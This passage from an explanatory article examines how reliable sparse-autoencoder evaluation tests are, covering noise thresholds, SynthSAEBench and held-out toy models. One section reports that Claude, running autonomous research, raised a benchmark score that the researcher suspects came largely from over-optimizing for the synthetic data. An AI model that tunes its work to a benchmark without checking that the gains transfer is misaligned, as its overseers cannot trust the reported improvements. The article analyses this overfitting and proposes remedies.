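- Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP), which switches off the N latents that matter most to a classifier for one class, such as a profession, and checks that classifiers for other classes are unaffected
- Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), which trains a classifier on biased examples, for instance ones in which all the doctors are men, then measures how much of the bias disappears when N latents associated with gender are switched off

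Chanin first ran each test five times on one Gemma Scope autoencoder, changing only the evaluation's random seed, so any difference between runs was noise. He then followed four autoencoders, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, through training to see whether their scores improved. Finally, he built versions of the probing, TPP and SCR tests for SynthSAEBench, where the features are known and MCC can be computed. He checked whether the scores of 35 autoencoders rose with MCC.

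| Test | Mean score | Smallest reliable difference | During training | Rank correlation with MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, k = 5 | 0.800 | 0.008 | Improves | Not tested separately |
| Sparse probing, k = 5 | 0.852 | 0.012 | Improves | +0.49 to +0.87 at k = 16 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.016 | Improves | Can't be tested |
| RAVEL disentanglement | 0.706 | 0.004 | Improves | Can't be tested |
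| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 0.031 | Declines for both BatchTopK autoencoders | +0.65 |
| SCR, N = 500 | 0.351 | 0.086 | Declines | −0.64 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 0.083 | Declines | −0.03 at N = 10, +0.46 at N = 100 |

A score that falls during training is reason to suspect the metric, but training might also make an autoencoder worse in some respect, for example by increasing absorption. The test with known features helps to rule this out for SCR. At N = 500, better autoencoders got lower scores, and even at the standard setting of N = 10, a perfect dictionary scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones. Chanin recommends that researchers stop using SCR and TPP.

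The more reliable tests can miss severe damage to the decoder. When Chanin shuffled the decoder of a Gemma Scope autoencoder, giving every latent another latent's direction, the scores on sparse probing, sae-probes and automated interpretability barely changed. These tests use only the encoder, so they can't detect wrong decoder directions. RAVEL's score did fall, from 0.70 to 0.29. Scores on SCR and TPP fell to about zero, so these two tests detect severe damage even though they rank trained autoencoders poorly.

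Small improvements are the hardest to confirm. Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka autoencoder that differed only in how many nested blocks each training step used, and trained each version with three random seeds. He could confidently distinguish differences between the versions from chance on only seven of the 34 metrics. Four of those measured reconstruction, and the other three were sae-probes at k = 1 and k = 5 and RAVEL disentanglement. On nine metrics, a different version scored best for each seed. Chance alone would produce that result 3 times in 8, so on these metrics a single run gives almost no evidence about which version is best.

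### Working out one comparison

Suppose a new autoencoder raises its sae-probes score at k = 5 from 0.800 to 0.812, and its TPP score at N = 50 from 0.094 to 0.150. The second gain looks far more impressive because it is 60% of the original score, while the first is only 1.5%.

Chanin's threshold for comparing two single evaluations is

2.78 × √2 × s = 3.93s

where s is the standard deviation over the five reseeded runs. The √2 is there because both scores are noisy, and 2.78 is the 95% value of the t-distribution for a standard deviation estimated from five runs. For sae-probes, s is 0.002, which gives 0.008, so the gain of 0.012 is larger than evaluation noise would normally produce. For TPP, s is 0.021, which gives 0.083, so the gain of 0.056 could easily be noise. TPP would have to reach 0.177, nearly double its original value, before one evaluation of each autoencoder could show an improvement.

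Repeating the evaluation lowers the threshold. With three evaluations of each autoencoder, Chanin's formula gives a threshold of about 2.3s, or 0.048 for TPP, and with five it gives about 1.5s, or 0.031. (The paper states smaller multiples, 1.6 and 1.0, which don't follow from the formula.) Three evaluations would therefore detect a true TPP gain of this size about half the time or slightly more. But TPP tends to fall as autoencoders train, so a reliable increase in it wouldn't clearly be an improvement.

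These thresholds also don't account for the noise from training. Scores usually differ more between two autoencoders trained with the same recipe but different seeds than between two evaluations of the same autoencoder. A gain of 0.012 on sae-probes means that the new autoencoder probably scores higher than the old one, but to claim that the new recipe is better, researchers need several training runs of each recipe and the standard deviation between those runs. These runs take most of the time, at 12 hours or more each.

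### When a method is tuned to the benchmark

Experiments that take little compute also make it easy to overfit to a toy benchmark. In *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs*, David Chanin (2026) described asking Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to improve a sparse autoencoder's performance on SynthSAEBench. Claude raised the F1 score from 0.88 to 0.95 overnight, then to 0.97 within another day, with occasional suggestions from Chanin. The final score matched that of probes trained on the true labels, which Chanin hadn't thought a sparse autoencoder could do on this benchmark.

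Luck can't explain the 0.09 gain in F1. If someone tries 100 worthless changes and keeps the best, its score will be about 2.5 standard deviations too high on average. On SynthSAEBench the standard deviation between runs is below 0.005, so such a search would add at most about 0.013 to F1. The same search on TPP at N = 50 would add about 0.05, which is more than half of the typical score.

A method can also overfit in a way that fresh data from the same formula can't reveal. SynthSAEBench generates every vector from the same frequencies, hierarchy and spread of strengths, and a method can come to depend on these. When readers raised this possibility, Chanin replied in the comments on *Letting Claude do Autonomous Research to Improve SAEs* that he suspected many of the high scores were "just Claude over-optimizing for this specific synthetic model".

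The result also undermines one of the five patterns that SynthSAEBench shared with language models, which is that probes beat autoencoders. Claude's autoencoder closed that gap on the benchmark. Unless it also closes the gap on language models, the match held only for the autoencoders that existed when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made the comparison. A benchmark that ranks existing methods correctly can still mislead people who optimize new methods for it.

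F1 wasn't a complete measure of success on the benchmark either, since the new autoencoder's directions still matched the true ones imperfectly. Even when Chanin trained a decoder with 4,096 latents on the true firings, MCC reached only about 0.87. We would expect this from hedging when there are fewer latents than features.

One of Claude's changes shows how a gain might depend on the toy data. Claude found a 2010 paper on dictionary learning and turned its algorithm, LISTA, into an encoder. In its basic form, LISTA makes a first guess at the strengths, subtracts the resulting reconstruction from the input, and uses a fraction η of the difference to correct the guess. In the earlier SynthSAEBench-style sample, "animal" has a true strength of 5.5 and "snow" 4.6, but overlap inflates their readouts to 8.26 and 7.90. The vector reconstructed from these readouts is too large, so one correction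 with η = 0.3 lowers them to 6.84 and 6.41, removing about half of the error.

When Chanin tried LISTA on language models, η = 0.3 seemed to break the autoencoder, and the effect of smaller values couldn't be distinguished from noise. He estimated that properly evaluating a single change would cost over $1,000. This early test gives no evidence that any of the gain carries over, though it doesn't show that Claude's other changes fail.

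The failure may occur because active latents overlap more in language models than in toy data, though nobody appears to have tested this. The correction multiplies the error that a group of latents shares by 1 − ηλ, where λ grows with their overlap. With η = 0.3, the two latents above, which have a cosine of 0.6, give a λ of 1.6, and their shared error shrinks by 48%. If 100 latents are active with an average cosine of 0.1, λ is about 11 and the factor is about −2.3, so the correction reverses the shared error and more than doubles its size. This problem would not show up on SynthSAEBench because its directions are random and their overlaps mostly cancel out.

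### Held-out toy models

The standard remedy for overfitting is to test on data not used in development. For toy benchmarks, this means holding out whole toy models with different statistics, since new vectors from the same formula share all its peculiarities. A reader suggested varying the correlations and frequencies to see whether the best settings transfer, and Chanin said he planned to build a suite of such models. Another suggestion was to have a second copy of Claude search, within reasonable limits, for toy data settings that break the new autoencoder.

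Chanin applied this idea on a small scale to check the evaluation tests. He recomputed each test's correlation with MCC on three variants of SynthSAEBench, in which features fired half as often, fired 1.5 times as often, or varied 2.5 times as much in strength. Across the original and the variants, sparse probing's correlation for single features ranged from +0.58 to +1.00 when he included deliberately damaged autoencoders and a perfect one, while SCR's ranged from +0.13 to +0.64. Among trained autoencoders alone, SCR's correlation ranged from −0.10 to +0.90, which Chanin takes as strong evidence against it. But each variant had only five trained autoencoders, so a moderate true correlation could produce both values. The variants did show that sparse probing's good result didn't depend on one choice of frequencies, which the original benchmark couldn't show.

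The held-out set should differ from the data used to improve the method, most of all in the properties that researchers can't measure in a language model. These include how often a parent feature fires without its children, how strongly features are correlated, how widely their strengths vary and how many features there are per latent. The held-out set should also include data from other generators, because all variants of SynthSAEBench have random directions and no noise. The crowded data of Korznikov and colleagues would add heavy interference, and the word dataset of Prieto and colleagues would add learned directions, though it lacks an undisputed list of features to score against.

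The researcher has to finalize the method, including any rule for choosing L0 or η on new data, before using the held-out models. If the method fails on one of them and the researcher adjusts it in response, that model becomes part of the development set and the researcher needs a new held-out model.

When a method fails on a language model, the failure can suggest how to change the toy data. In the LISTA case, a researcher could give SynthSAEBench's directions a shared component, so that active features overlap as much as active latents do in Gemma-2-2B, and run the encoder again. If η = 0.3 now fails on the toy data too, overlap becomes a plausible explanation. If overlap is the cause, subtracting the shared component from real activations before training should allow a larger η. If LISTA still works on the altered data, the cause is probably something else, and the assumption about noise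 would be a sensible one to change next.
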